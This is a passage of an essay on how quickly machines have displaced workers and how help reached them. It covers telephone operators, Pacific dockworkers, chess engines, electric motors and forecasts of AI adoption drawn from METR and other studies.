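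Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the uneven timing of these switches to measure their effects. Lawrence, Massachusetts, for example, changed over in 1924, but the similar town of Lowell, ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. The dates come from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. The main analysis covers about 2,850 towns and cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so the comparison allows for different trends in places of different sizes.

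To find out what happened to the operators, the researchers had to follow women who had often changed their names when they married. They used family trees that amateur genealogists had linked to census records, and traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. Where possible, they compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances from her own neighbourhood.

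Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be working as operators than they would otherwise have been. This figure is small mainly because most young operators would have left anyway. Women over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job, lost the most. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to be in any paid work, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Very few moved to another job in the telephone industry or to a switchboard at another firm. The effects on younger operators' employment were smaller and less certain.

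A government survey published in 1933 gives more detail on 78 women who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later the telephone companies had taken back 18 of them, and 33 had found work elsewhere, such as in shops and offices. Many had been unemployed in between and ended up with lower pay. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them jobs, which seems to be most of the help the women received. Congress created a national system of unemployment insurance in 1935, but that was a response to the Depression, which had put millions of other people out of work.

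Young women who reached working age after a city switched fared much better. The switch cut the number of young operators by 50% to 80%, which removed nearly 2% of all jobs for young, native-born white women. Yet women entering the workforce afterwards were just as likely to have a job as those in cities that had not switched. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid work in restaurants and cafés. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell as these women took other jobs, although the wage data are limited. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which suggests that firms found new work for the women whom telephone companies no longer hired.

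Feigenbaum and Gross's study of telephone operators is some of the best evidence that a local economy can absorb the loss of a common job. But comparing cities cannot measure how much they all benefited from the national boom in office work. The share of working women outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from about 20% in 1900 to nearly 50% in 1950. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the loss of operators' jobs tended to outweigh the new ones where other demand was weak, in manufacturing towns and during the Depression. A machine that could also type and serve food would have removed the jobs that women moved into.

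Most of the change was not visible in national figures. The census counted 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, so there were more operators after two decades of automation than before it began. The change was clearer in the share of operators who were women aged 16 to 25, which fell from about two-thirds to little more than a quarter as the companies kept experienced women for complicated calls and hired fewer beginners. Horse breeders had similarly cut back long before the number of working animals fell much.

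### The Pacific dockworkers

In the 1950s, dockworkers on America's Pacific coast still moved most general cargo by hand, and their contracts contained many rules that preserved work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes several of them. For many goods, a sling could carry no more than 2,100 pounds. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to be moved to another pallet on the pier before it could go aboard. Eight men were usually assigned to each hatch, with four resting at any time.

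These rules gave the dockworkers something to bargain with. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, negotiated for the whole coast, so a shipowner could not avoid it by using another Pacific port. Employers hired through a hiring hall and could not simply bring in other men. The union had also shown in 1948 that it could sustain a long dispute. Employers needed its agreement to use pallets and lifting machines properly.

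West Coast dock employers had offered since the early 1950s to share the gains from new machinery. According to *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979), the union came to accept the idea because high handling costs were driving coastal cargo onto lorries and trains, and because its leaders feared that the government might eventually impose a settlement they liked less. In 1957 the union's leaders decided informally to let employers buy out the work rules. The two sides then took three years to agree on what the employers were buying and what it was worth.

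Employers and the union signed the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* in October 1960. Employers gained the right to change working methods, bring in machines and stop hiring unnecessary men, as long as they did not make individuals work dangerously fast. In return they promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, which with $1.5 million already set aside made $29 million. The money would fund early retirement, lump sums on leaving, death and disability benefits, and a guaranteed minimum weekly income, which the union had proposed to set at 35 hours' basic pay. The settlement banned layoffs caused by automation.

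The income guarantee applied only if machines or new methods had reduced the work, so it would not cover work lost to a recession. If the fund ran short, the guarantees and benefits would shrink. Employers could also cut their payments by up to $13,650 for each day that dockworkers stopped work in breach of the agreement.

*Mechanization on the Waterfront*, on the San Francisco local history site FoundSF, estimates that the employers saved about $200 million over the life of the agreement, roughly seven times what they paid into the fund. AJOT, a shipping trade journal, reports 16,002 registered dockworkers on the coast in 1960, so the fund came to about $1,800 each, or about 18 weeks' basic pay at 35 hours a week. The men also received ordinary wage increases, and those who retired could collect a bonus of $7,920. Younger men had less to gain, and more than a third of the members voted against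 the deal.

The agreement did not cover the union's partly registered workers, known as B men, or the casual labourers the ports also used. FoundSF's *B Men and Automation* complains that these men did most of the heavy work in the ships' holds, where the pace increased most. The account is hostile to the union's leadership and may exaggerate, but the text of the agreement supports its main point, because only fully registered men received the guarantee and the benefits.

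The income guarantee also came too early to be much use. Trade was growing, and dockworkers' total hours rose from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966. When the agreement was renewed in 1966, the union won its largest wage increase ever and a retirement payment of up to $13,000, but the new contract no longer guaranteed weekly pay. Some 42% of members voted against it. Shipping companies then moved rapidly to containers, which cut the labour needed for a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*. By 1970 total hours were 26% below their 1966 level.

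In July 1971 the dockworkers began a strike that lasted 134 days, interrupted by a court order President Nixon obtained. Weekly pay and the right to handle containers were among the main issues. The settlement of February 1972 guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week, and a charge of a dollar a ton on some containers helped fund it. The guarantee was still in place in 1977, when dockworkers handled nearly three times as much cargo as in 1960, in about half the hours.

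The workforce shrank mostly because men retired and the ports did not replace them. AJOT reports that between 1960 and 1970 the number of registered dockworkers fell by 10% on the Pacific coast and by 35% on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. The agreement may explain some of this difference, but traffic also grew at different rates on the two coasts, and eastern dockworkers negotiated income guarantees of their own in the 1960s.

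### How long help took

How long help took to arrive depends on when one starts counting. The delays below start at the first clear loss of pay or work, except for mill children, where they start when factories were already large employers.

| Workers | When harm began | What was done | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | Pay falling from about 1800 | Parliament refused a minimum wage in 1808 and again in the 1830s | No effective help before the trade died out some 60 years later |
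| Children in cotton mills | 60,000 people in spinning factories by 1788 | Factory Act with inspectors, 1833 | At least 45 years |
| Telephone operators | AT&T's first switches, about 1920 | Some help from employers in finding jobs; unemployment insurance law, 1935 | Little or none for job-finding; about 15 years for insurance |
| Pacific dockworkers: retirement money and ban on layoffs | Hours falling after 1966 | Agreement of 1960 | Help came 6 years early |
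| Pacific dockworkers: lasting pay guarantee | Hours falling after 1966 | Settlement of 1972 | About 6 years |

Help came fastest where employers needed the workers' consent. The dockworkers could delay a change that was worth far more to the shipowners than it cost to compensate a few thousand men. Mill owners, by contrast, could install power looms without the agreement of the weavers, who worked in their own cottages. The dockworkers' advantage depended on bargaining while employers still needed them, since employers would have had much less reason to pay them afterward.

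The ports' register also helped, because it established who was entitled to a payment and stopped newcomers from joining to claim one. Any fund for handloom weavers would have had to cover a quarter of a million people, in a trade that more people entered whenever pay rose. A shrinking workforce was easier to protect when many members were near retirement or, like the operators, would soon have left anyway. Growing demand made the dockworkers' first agreement cheap to honour, but it also led the union to give up the income guarantee just before its members needed it.

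Even under these favourable conditions, three years passed between the union's decision to sell its rules and the signing of the agreement. Parliament held a full inquiry into the weavers' complaints nearly three decades after their first major defeat, and the inquiry changed very little.

Five rows from three industries are too few to show a typical delay, and the workers whom historians can study in detail are unusual. We know about the weavers partly because they rioted and petitioned until Parliament questioned them, and about the dockworkers because their union and employers recorded everything they agreed. People who quietly left a trade for a better one rarely prompted an inquiry, so displacement may look more harmful than it usually was. But the women who made lace at home and the casual labourers whom the dock agreement left out had no organisation to record what they asked for.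 If there were many such groups, the usual response to displacement was probably no help.

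## Can steady progress in machines bring sudden replacement?

If machines take decades to replace people, help that takes decades to arrange can still arrive in time. Andy Jones, the Anthropic researcher who compared people with horses in 2025, expects replacement to come much sooner. He argues that machines can improve at a steady pace for a century with little effect on most workers, then overtake them within a few years without any burst of invention.

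### Jones's argument

In *Horses*, a five-minute talk, Jones says engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years after 1700, with no noticeable effect on horses for the first 120 years. He says 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950, although on farms the decline took about forty years.

Jones says computer chess has improved by 50 Elo points a year since 1985. In the Elo rating system, the gap between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's score. He says a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later.

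AI spending has also grown steadily. Jones puts worldwide spending on AI data centres at about 2% of American national income a year, and says it has been doubling and will probably keep doubling for several years. But the change in his own work was sudden. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff were answering about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Anthropic's AI model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions Jones used to get had gone, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. He hopes people will get the two decades he thinks horses had, but expects much less.

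### How a threshold works

Suppose a machine's performance, meaning the quality of its work for a given cost, grows by a factor *r* each year. The easiest of a worker's tasks needs performance *m* for parity, and the hardest needs *R* times as much. If the machine reaches *m* today, it will reach the hardest task after *T* years, where:

m · r^T = R · m, so T = ln R / ln r

The table works this out for invented values.

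| Spread of the tasks (R) | Machines improve 20% a decade | 20% a year | Double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 years | 3.8 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 126 years | 12.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | 379 years | 38 years | 10 years |

The quiet period before machines can do the first task follows the same rule. If machines start out a factor *Q* short of the easiest task, they need ln Q / ln r years to reach it. With Q = 1,000 and R = 10, the quiet period is three times as long as the passage from the easiest task to the hardest, however fast machines improve. Because the quiet period depends on how far machines start from the easiest task and the passage depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty, a long quiet period does not indicate that the passage will be slow.

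Jobs can disappear more abruptly than tasks. If jobs with ten core tasks last until machines can do all ten, 65% of them remain when machines can do 90% of tasks. If machines take on tasks at a steady rate, all of those remaining jobs disappear in the last tenth of the time machines take to go from doing none of the tasks to doing all of them. If that takes 12.6 years, the last tenth is about 15 months. Something similar happened to farm horses, since most farmers who bought an early tractor kept a team for the work it couldn't do. But employers can also combine what is left of several jobs and hire fewer people, which would spread the losses out.

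The formula's main weakness is that it treats performance as a single number. The Fordson tractor pulled well but could not weed between rows of maize, and more power would not have helped. When a machine lacks the right shape or the right kind of skill, the timing of replacement depends on when somebody invents a different machine, which cannot be predicted from a trend line.

### Engines

At 20% a decade, engines improve about 1.7-fold in thirty years, and only 1.44-fold in the twenty years Jones gives for the horses' disappearance. This trend could explain the loss only if engines caught up with horses at nearly all their work during that 1.44-fold improvement.

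Engines replaced horses in different jobs over more than a century. The economist DeLong, in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, recalls that James Watt defined horsepower to sell steam engines. Watt estimated the pull and speed of a horse turning a mill wheel so that he could tell mill owners how many horses an engine would replace. Some horses were therefore losing work to engines well before 1820. Stagecoach horses lost theirs in the 1830s, city horses from about 1910, and the horses that weeded maize only after the Farmall tractor appeared in the mid-1920s. From Watt's engines of 1800 to the Farmall is about 125 years, long enough for a trend of 20% per decade to produce a tenfold improvement. By the formula, steady progress in engines should have replaced horses very slowly, and for most of that time it did.

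Jones's figure for the trend is reasonable. By DeLong's rough figures, steam engines turned 0.5% of their fuel's energy into useful work around 1750, 2% in 1800, 10% in 1850 and 20% in 1900. That is an average improvement of 28% a decade, but the pace fell from 38% a decade in the first half of the nineteenth century to 15% in the second. A typical American power station burning fossil fuel now converts about 40%, only twice the 1900 figure. If these numbers are roughly right, efficiency was improving more slowly when horses lost most of their work than it had been earlier.

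The type of engine, its size and its price seem to have mattered more than its fuel efficiency. Petrol engines eventually made tractors light enough for fields where steam engines got stuck. Ford's price cut of 1922 gave farmers 58% more tractor for their money, as much as they would have gained from 25 years of progress at 20% a decade. New designs such as the Farmall then let tractors do jobs that no gain in fuel efficiency would have made possible.

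The history of engines supports Jones's conclusion better than his explanation. Horses did lose their work quickly after a long period of safety, but the speed came from a series of new designs and lower prices. An observer who relied on the efficiency trend would therefore have had no warning.

### Chess

Jones is right about the pace of computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since 1984, when the best reached 1,631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), an average gain of 54 points a year. Jones's starting date of 1985 matches the series in Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), which also uses the Swedish ratings. Progress was also fairly smooth. In the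 Swedish ratings to 2018, AI Impacts found no jump as large as ten years of normal progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress and came when the association introduced faster computers and a much stronger program at about the same time.

His ten years do not follow from that pace, however. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of:

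E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A grandmaster with an expected score of 90% leads by 400 · log₁₀ 9, or about 382 points, and one with an expected score of 10% trails by the same amount. Going from 90% to 10% therefore takes a change of 763 points, or just over 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years, the grandmaster's expected score would have dropped from 90% to about 34%.

The dates are also too late. By 2000 the best programs were already level with leading grandmasters. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in July 2000 the program Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 against a field that included Vladimir Kramnik and Viswanathan Anand. In matches organised by Harvard University, people scored 84% against computers in 1989 and 65% in 1995. In Bilbao, teams of elite players scored 29% in 2004 and 33% in 2005. The opponents differed between events, but even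 this smaller swing took about 15 years. The last known win by a person against a top program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005.

An individual player could be overtaken more quickly. In 1978 the international master David Levy won a ten-year bet that no computer would beat him. In April 1984 he beat the reigning computer champion, Cray Blitz, 4–0, but less than six years later, in December 1989, he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought. Eight games are too few to measure the change precisely.

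Chess players as a group had far longer. AI Impacts puts the first complete chess program at about 800 points, a beginner's rating, in 1957, though it warns that the evidence is poor. The best program passed the best human rating 49 years later, in 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902 against Kasparov's 2,851. The threshold formula gives a similar answer. A gain of 50 Elo points a year multiplies a program's odds of winning by 1.33 each year, so r = 1.33. Going from nine-to-one odds against the program to nine-to-one in its favour is an 81-fold change, which takes 15 years. Going from a beginner's rating to Kasparov's is a 134,000-fold change, which takes 41 years.

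The time machines take to cross the range of human skill varies a lot between fields. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at Go, and about 20 to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. Image classification programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. That is a narrower range of skill than in the two games, which may explain much of the difference. But most employers only need a machine that matches their current staff, many of whom may be about equally good.

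### When people and computers played as partners

For a while after machines began beating strong chess players, those players could still help the machines play better. In 1998 Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. Eight large online tournaments from 2005 to 2008 allowed any combination of people and programs, and amateurs who were good at using chess software won the first.

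It is harder to show that such teams were better than computers alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 team performances from these tournaments with about as many by unaided computers in the same years, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the stronger program's choices. But they did slightly worse than the computers when measured by the size of their mistakes. The result depends partly on one series of computer matches in which the programs played unusually well.

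In 2014 the English player Anson Williams and his helpers won the Freestyle Battle, a tournament with 30 entrants (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). By then the economist Tyler Cowen and others doubted that human partners still added much to the machines' play, and in 2017 an unaided program won a similar event, with the best human-led team third. So if people did improve on the machines' play, they may have continued to do so for ten or fifteen years after losing to them.

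People may still add something when they have days to think about each move. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Edwards, the correspondence chess champion, says he supplied new opening ideas and long-term plans, then checked them by computer. He has powerful computers but denies that the best machine simply won, and he says programs plan poorly in positions with fixed structures. Edwards has a reason to think well of his own contribution, but his opponents could use strong programs too.

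Chess is therefore a good example of machines passing people in ability, but not of machines replacing them. Stafford points out in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people now play and watch chess than ever before. But a company that wants its questions answered has no reason to prefer people if machines answer them better.

### One task at one company

Jones's own case is closer to ordinary work, and it shows that a machine can meet new demand as well as take over existing work, which the usual account of automation misses. If his colleagues' workload fell as much as his, Claude took over from people only about 3,200 of the 30,000 questions it answered each month. The rest, nearly nine-tenths, were questions that the long-serving staff had not been getting before, although some of the growth may simply reflect hiring. Cheaper rail transport brought extra traffic that created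 short hauls for horses. New staff likewise asked far more questions when Claude made answers cheaper, but almost none of this extra demand created work for people.

The cost gap matters too. Jones says that Claude costs a thousandth of what he does. Falling prices for horses and feed delayed the switch to tractors, but if Jones had taken a 90% pay cut, he would still have cost a hundred times as much as Claude. When the gap is this large, only quality holds the machine back, and once it is good enough, the worker can't compete by accepting lower pay.

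Still, as Jones says himself, this was one part of one person's job, and he does not claim that the rest of his work went as quickly. He also does not report how good the answers were or how often someone had to correct them. Anthropic makes Claude, so it could try a new version at once without buying it or winning over sceptical staff. The six months therefore reflect how quickly keen users changed their habits as well as how quickly the model improved, and few employers would move that fast.

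### How fast is AI crossing the range of human work?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

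By May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it cannot tell how much further the newest models have advanced. A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers would accept from someone working alone. The tasks are mostly in software and research, where answers are fairly easy to check.

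*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study, found a different pattern. The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's list of what each occupation does, and kept only tasks that involve text and in which AI might save at least 10% of the time. They had 41 models attempt the tasks and collected more than 60,000 ratings of the results from people with experience of the work. Across all models, 60% of the answers were good enough to use without editing, 50% matched an average worker and 27% were better than that.

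Mertens and colleagues studied whether AI progress resembles a crashing wave, with models going from hopeless to reliable at some tasks almost overnight, or a rising tide, with performance improving everywhere. They looked at how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, a small improvement can turn failure into success on tasks just beyond the current limit, whereas a gentle decline means that performance on all tasks improves slowly together. For models that succeed at 60% of tasks of one length, their data imply a success rate of about 53% on tasks ten times as long, compared with about 34% in their re-analysis of METR's earlier data. They found the gentle decline in nearly every kind of work. They also concluded that neither very short tasks nor errors in people's time estimates could probably explain the difference from METR's results. The most likely reason is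 that METR's tasks have more definite answers.

The two sets of results can be compared by estimating how long success on a typical task would take to rise from 10% to 90%, the same 81-fold change in odds that took 15 years in chess. In the broad study, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The odds of success grew by about 42% a year, and at that rate the rise from 10% to 90% would take about twelve years. METR's steeper slope gives a little over seven years at its long-run doubling time and a little over three at its recent one. This is rough arithmetic on averages, but on these figures the kind of task makes a difference of several years.

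Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to overtake people suddenly across large groups of tasks, and that governments have several years to prepare. But their results also show that success rates differ modestly between short and long tasks. Across nearly the whole range of lengths they studied, the predicted success rate of the best models in mid-2024 fell from 67% on tasks of about six minutes to 44% on tasks of five days. The odds of success on the shortest of these tasks were only 2.6 times those on the longest. If the odds grow 42% a year, the longest tasks would reach any given success rate less than three years after the shortest. If employers switch to AI once it succeeds, say, 95% of the time, slow improvement in each task could still bring many tasks past that mark close together.

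Success rates on individual tasks must vary more than this, because the figures average over tasks of the same length. A 60% average could mean that models do six tasks in ten almost perfectly and fail at the other four. Success also varied by type of work, from 50% in legal work to 69% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Larger models were clearly better than small ones at short tasks but only slightly better at long ones. Reliability lagged far behind, and even the best models would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

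Mertens and colleagues project that, if progress continues at the same pace, the best models will do most of these tasks adequately 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They treat this as a fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow. The test conditions were also easier than those in most workplaces. Each task came with all the information needed, and none required working with files or going back and forth with other people.

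Anthropic's own measure has risen much faster. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This suggests that the change Jones described extended beyond answering questions. But Anthropic sells Claude and used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The measure also depends on a threshold. If Claude gradually takes on more of many similar projects, they may all move from "assisted" to "led" within a few months, and the index will jump even though Claude has improved steadily. That jump could be the sudden change Jones warns about or a result of where Anthropic set the threshold. To tell which, we would need to know whether people spent much less time on those projects in August than in February.

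## How long does replacement take once a machine is good enough?

An AI system that does a job well in tests doesn't replace anyone until an employer puts it to work. Anthropic put such a system to work within months, but employers often took decades to adopt earlier machines. American manufacturers first used electric motors in 1883. Engineers understood most of the advantages by about 1895, but motors did not supply half the power for factory machinery until about 1918.

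### Electric motors in American factories

A typical nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal line shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to each machine. The shafts turned all day even if few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop work in a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work went in.

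The energy researcher Warren Devine compiled the figures below in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The first two columns give shares of the power capacity that drove factory machines. The rest of that capacity came from water wheels, steam turbines and internal combustion engines.

| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines | Steam engines driving machines directly (million horsepower) |
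|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 4.6 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 8.0 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 12.0 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 11.5 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 6.9 |
| 1939 | 86% | 8% | 4.2 |

The economic historian Paul David (1990) made this slow start well known among economists. In 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and he estimated that lighting and factory motors both needed roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Steam capacity rose by half between 1899 and 1909 because factories were expanding so fast, even as the motors' share went from 5% to 25%. Someone who looked only at steam capacity in 1909 would have seen no sign of decline, but it fell by 40% in the 1920s.

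*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers at first replaced the steam engine with electric motors but kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms this way. From the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. Others gave every machine its own motor, but this did not become the usual method until after the First World War.

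Separate motors brought most of the benefit. Without shafts overhead, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building and put lights where the belts had been. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses. A fault now stopped one machine instead of a roomful. As the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* points out, nobody could get these results just by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor.

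### Why manufacturers waited

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow start largely to old factories that still worked. In an invented example, a steam-powered factory costs $10,000 a year to run, while an electric one would cost $6,000 a year to run plus $7,000 a year to pay for the new building and motors. The owner of the steam factory would lose $3,000 a year by switching, because he has already paid for his equipment and can't get the money back. But someone starting a new factory has to buy equipment either way. If a new steam plant would cost $6,000 a year to pay for, on top of the $10,000 to run it, electricity would save this person $3,000 a year.

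Both owners are making sensible decisions, so the two methods can coexist for as long as the old equipment lasts. Devine found that few manufacturers would scrap working equipment early, and that electricity companies had more success with firms that were building new premises. Some older plants kept turning line shafts with electric motors until the 1960s.

Manufacturers also lacked machines that suited electric motors. Toolmakers had always built machines with pulleys for belts. By 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted 30% of their range to take individual motors, but a textbook from 1928 still described built-in motors as only a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and needed less attention than direct-current ones, but operators could not easily vary their speed. Alternating-current motors became more useful as factories turned to specialised machines that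 ran at nearly constant speeds.

Electricity was often hard to buy. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity, which many small firms could not afford to do. By 1919 factories bought the power for 57% of their motor capacity. Politics and law contributed to this change. According to David and Wright, electricity companies largely escaped regulation by town governments, which helped them build regional networks, and their prices fell substantially from about 1914–17.

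Buying electric motors did not automatically raise a firm's output, because someone had to work out how to use them. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering and installation for free.

Electric motors also matched steam on cost at different times for different users. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell calculated that a workshop could buy five horsepower of electricity for the daily wage of the man who would otherwise look after a small steam engine. Motors took about 27 years from then to supply half of factory power, but for many of those years steam was still cheaper for large plants.

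The gains in output came late. Manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital that went into it, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright credit other causes besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. As with tractors, more expensive labour gave employers a reason to change their methods. The 1920s were also a good time to invest, so many firms were building the new factories that suited electric motors.

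### How long technologies take to reach a country

Electric motors are one case, and economists may have picked it because replacement was slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. Countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention, with a median of 35 years. This lag was shorter for newer technologies, falling by 4.3 years for every ten years later a technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

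Comin and Hobijn infer these dates from the way use grows, since a new technology spreads fast at first and then more slowly. In simplified form, with *T* for the year of arrival:

ln(use) = a + b · t + c · ln(t − T)

The yearly growth rate of use is then b + c/(t − T). If c = 1, the technology arrived about 20 years ago if use is growing 5 percentage points faster than its long-run trend, and about 50 years ago if it is growing 2 points faster. This method dates the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. It gave plausible and reasonably precise dates for about two-thirds of country-technology pairs.

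In 2026, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. These are some of the average lags in the paper.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
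| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lags shrink by about 1.1% with each later year of invention, so they halve roughly every 62 years. For technologies invented after 1990, the decline is 5.7% a year, but that estimate comes entirely from three generations of mobile network. The data also count people as reached by 4G if they live within range of a signal, even if they don't use it.

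Another problem with applying these figures to AI is that they measure the lag from invention rather than from parity, as solar power and electric cars show. The solar cell of 1954 was far too expensive to compete with a power station, and much of its 56-year lag was the time engineers needed to make it cheap. A long lag may therefore be a poor measure of how long buyers hesitate once a machine is good enough.

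A technology can also arrive long before people use it much. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates when a technology arrives from how intensively people use it, and Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as rich countries do. AI chatbots reached most countries within months of their release, so the lag was close to zero by Comin and Hobijn's kind of measure, but that doesn't measure how much work the chatbots took over.

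### The case that AI will spread like electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. A course page at Aalborg University summarises their forecast as gradual change over decades, with existing institutions able to keep people in control.

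In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products that companies build with it, early use, and the later adaptation of work. A language model is a method, an AI code editor is a product, and someone who uses the editor to make a simple app is an early adopter. He stresses that the gap between models and products is large, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. Progress on the tests that METR and others run could therefore be very fast without the later stages speeding up to match.

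Law and liability could slow those later stages further. A hospital that lets software read scans without a doctor has to know who will pay if the software misses a tumour, and insurers and regulators may want years of results before they agree to the change. Better software shortens that wait only if they accept evidence from tests in place of experience with patients.

According to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion guide from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that instant access to an AI model doesn't make it quick to integrate into people's work. This is their reply to the objection that AI could spread faster than earlier machines because anyone with a phone can use a new model on the day it comes out, whereas factories had to be built. They also find it hard to agree on a middle position with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds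 up its own development and transforms the world within a few years. The two sides have different assumptions about how technology changes society, so they draw different conclusions from the same observations.

### The case that it will spread faster

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because electricity's slow adoption is a reason to expect delay with AI only if the same things delay both, and several of them look weaker for AI.

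Factory owners kept their steam engines because they had already paid for them. Employers pay workers month by month, so apart from any severance pay, they start saving as soon as someone leaves. They also already have the computers needed to use AI. AT&T had to build an automatic exchange in each city before it could replace the operators there, whereas an AI company can give every customer a better model on the same day.

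The remaining factor is the cost of reorganising the work. Suppose a clerk costs $60,000 a year, an AI system that can do the job costs $5,000 a year, and the employer must spend $100,000 to connect it to records, check its results and change procedures. The switch pays for itself in about 22 months. If AI systems could do most of that reorganisation themselves and cut its cost to $10,000, the switch would pay for itself in under ten weeks. If the reorganisation still cost $100,000 but the AI system were free, it would take 20 months.

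The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether AI can do the work of integration. In Detroit in 1905, engineers had to visit each factory and plan the installation. AI systems can already write much of the software that connects one program to another, and they may come to design the missing complementary products, as toolmakers had to for electric motors. But an AI system can't authorize its own access to patients' records or take legal responsibility for a mistake. Managers may also be slow to approve changes that threaten their departments, even if the plan costs nothing to draw up.

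New firms could get around some of this resistance. In the 1920s, new factories adopted separate motors most easily because they had no shafts to remove. A new firm that organises its work around AI from the start has no staff to move or procedures to change, and it may need much less capital than a factory did. If such firms can charge less, established firms may have to change quickly or lose their customers. This is likely to happen fastest in fields like software and marketing, and slowest where the law requires a licence or a human signature.

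Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems strongest for the next few years and for regulated work. It is weaker as a forecast over decades because it relies on people continuing to do the slow part, and a general substitute for human labour could by definition do most of that too.

### Use, tasks and jobs in 2026

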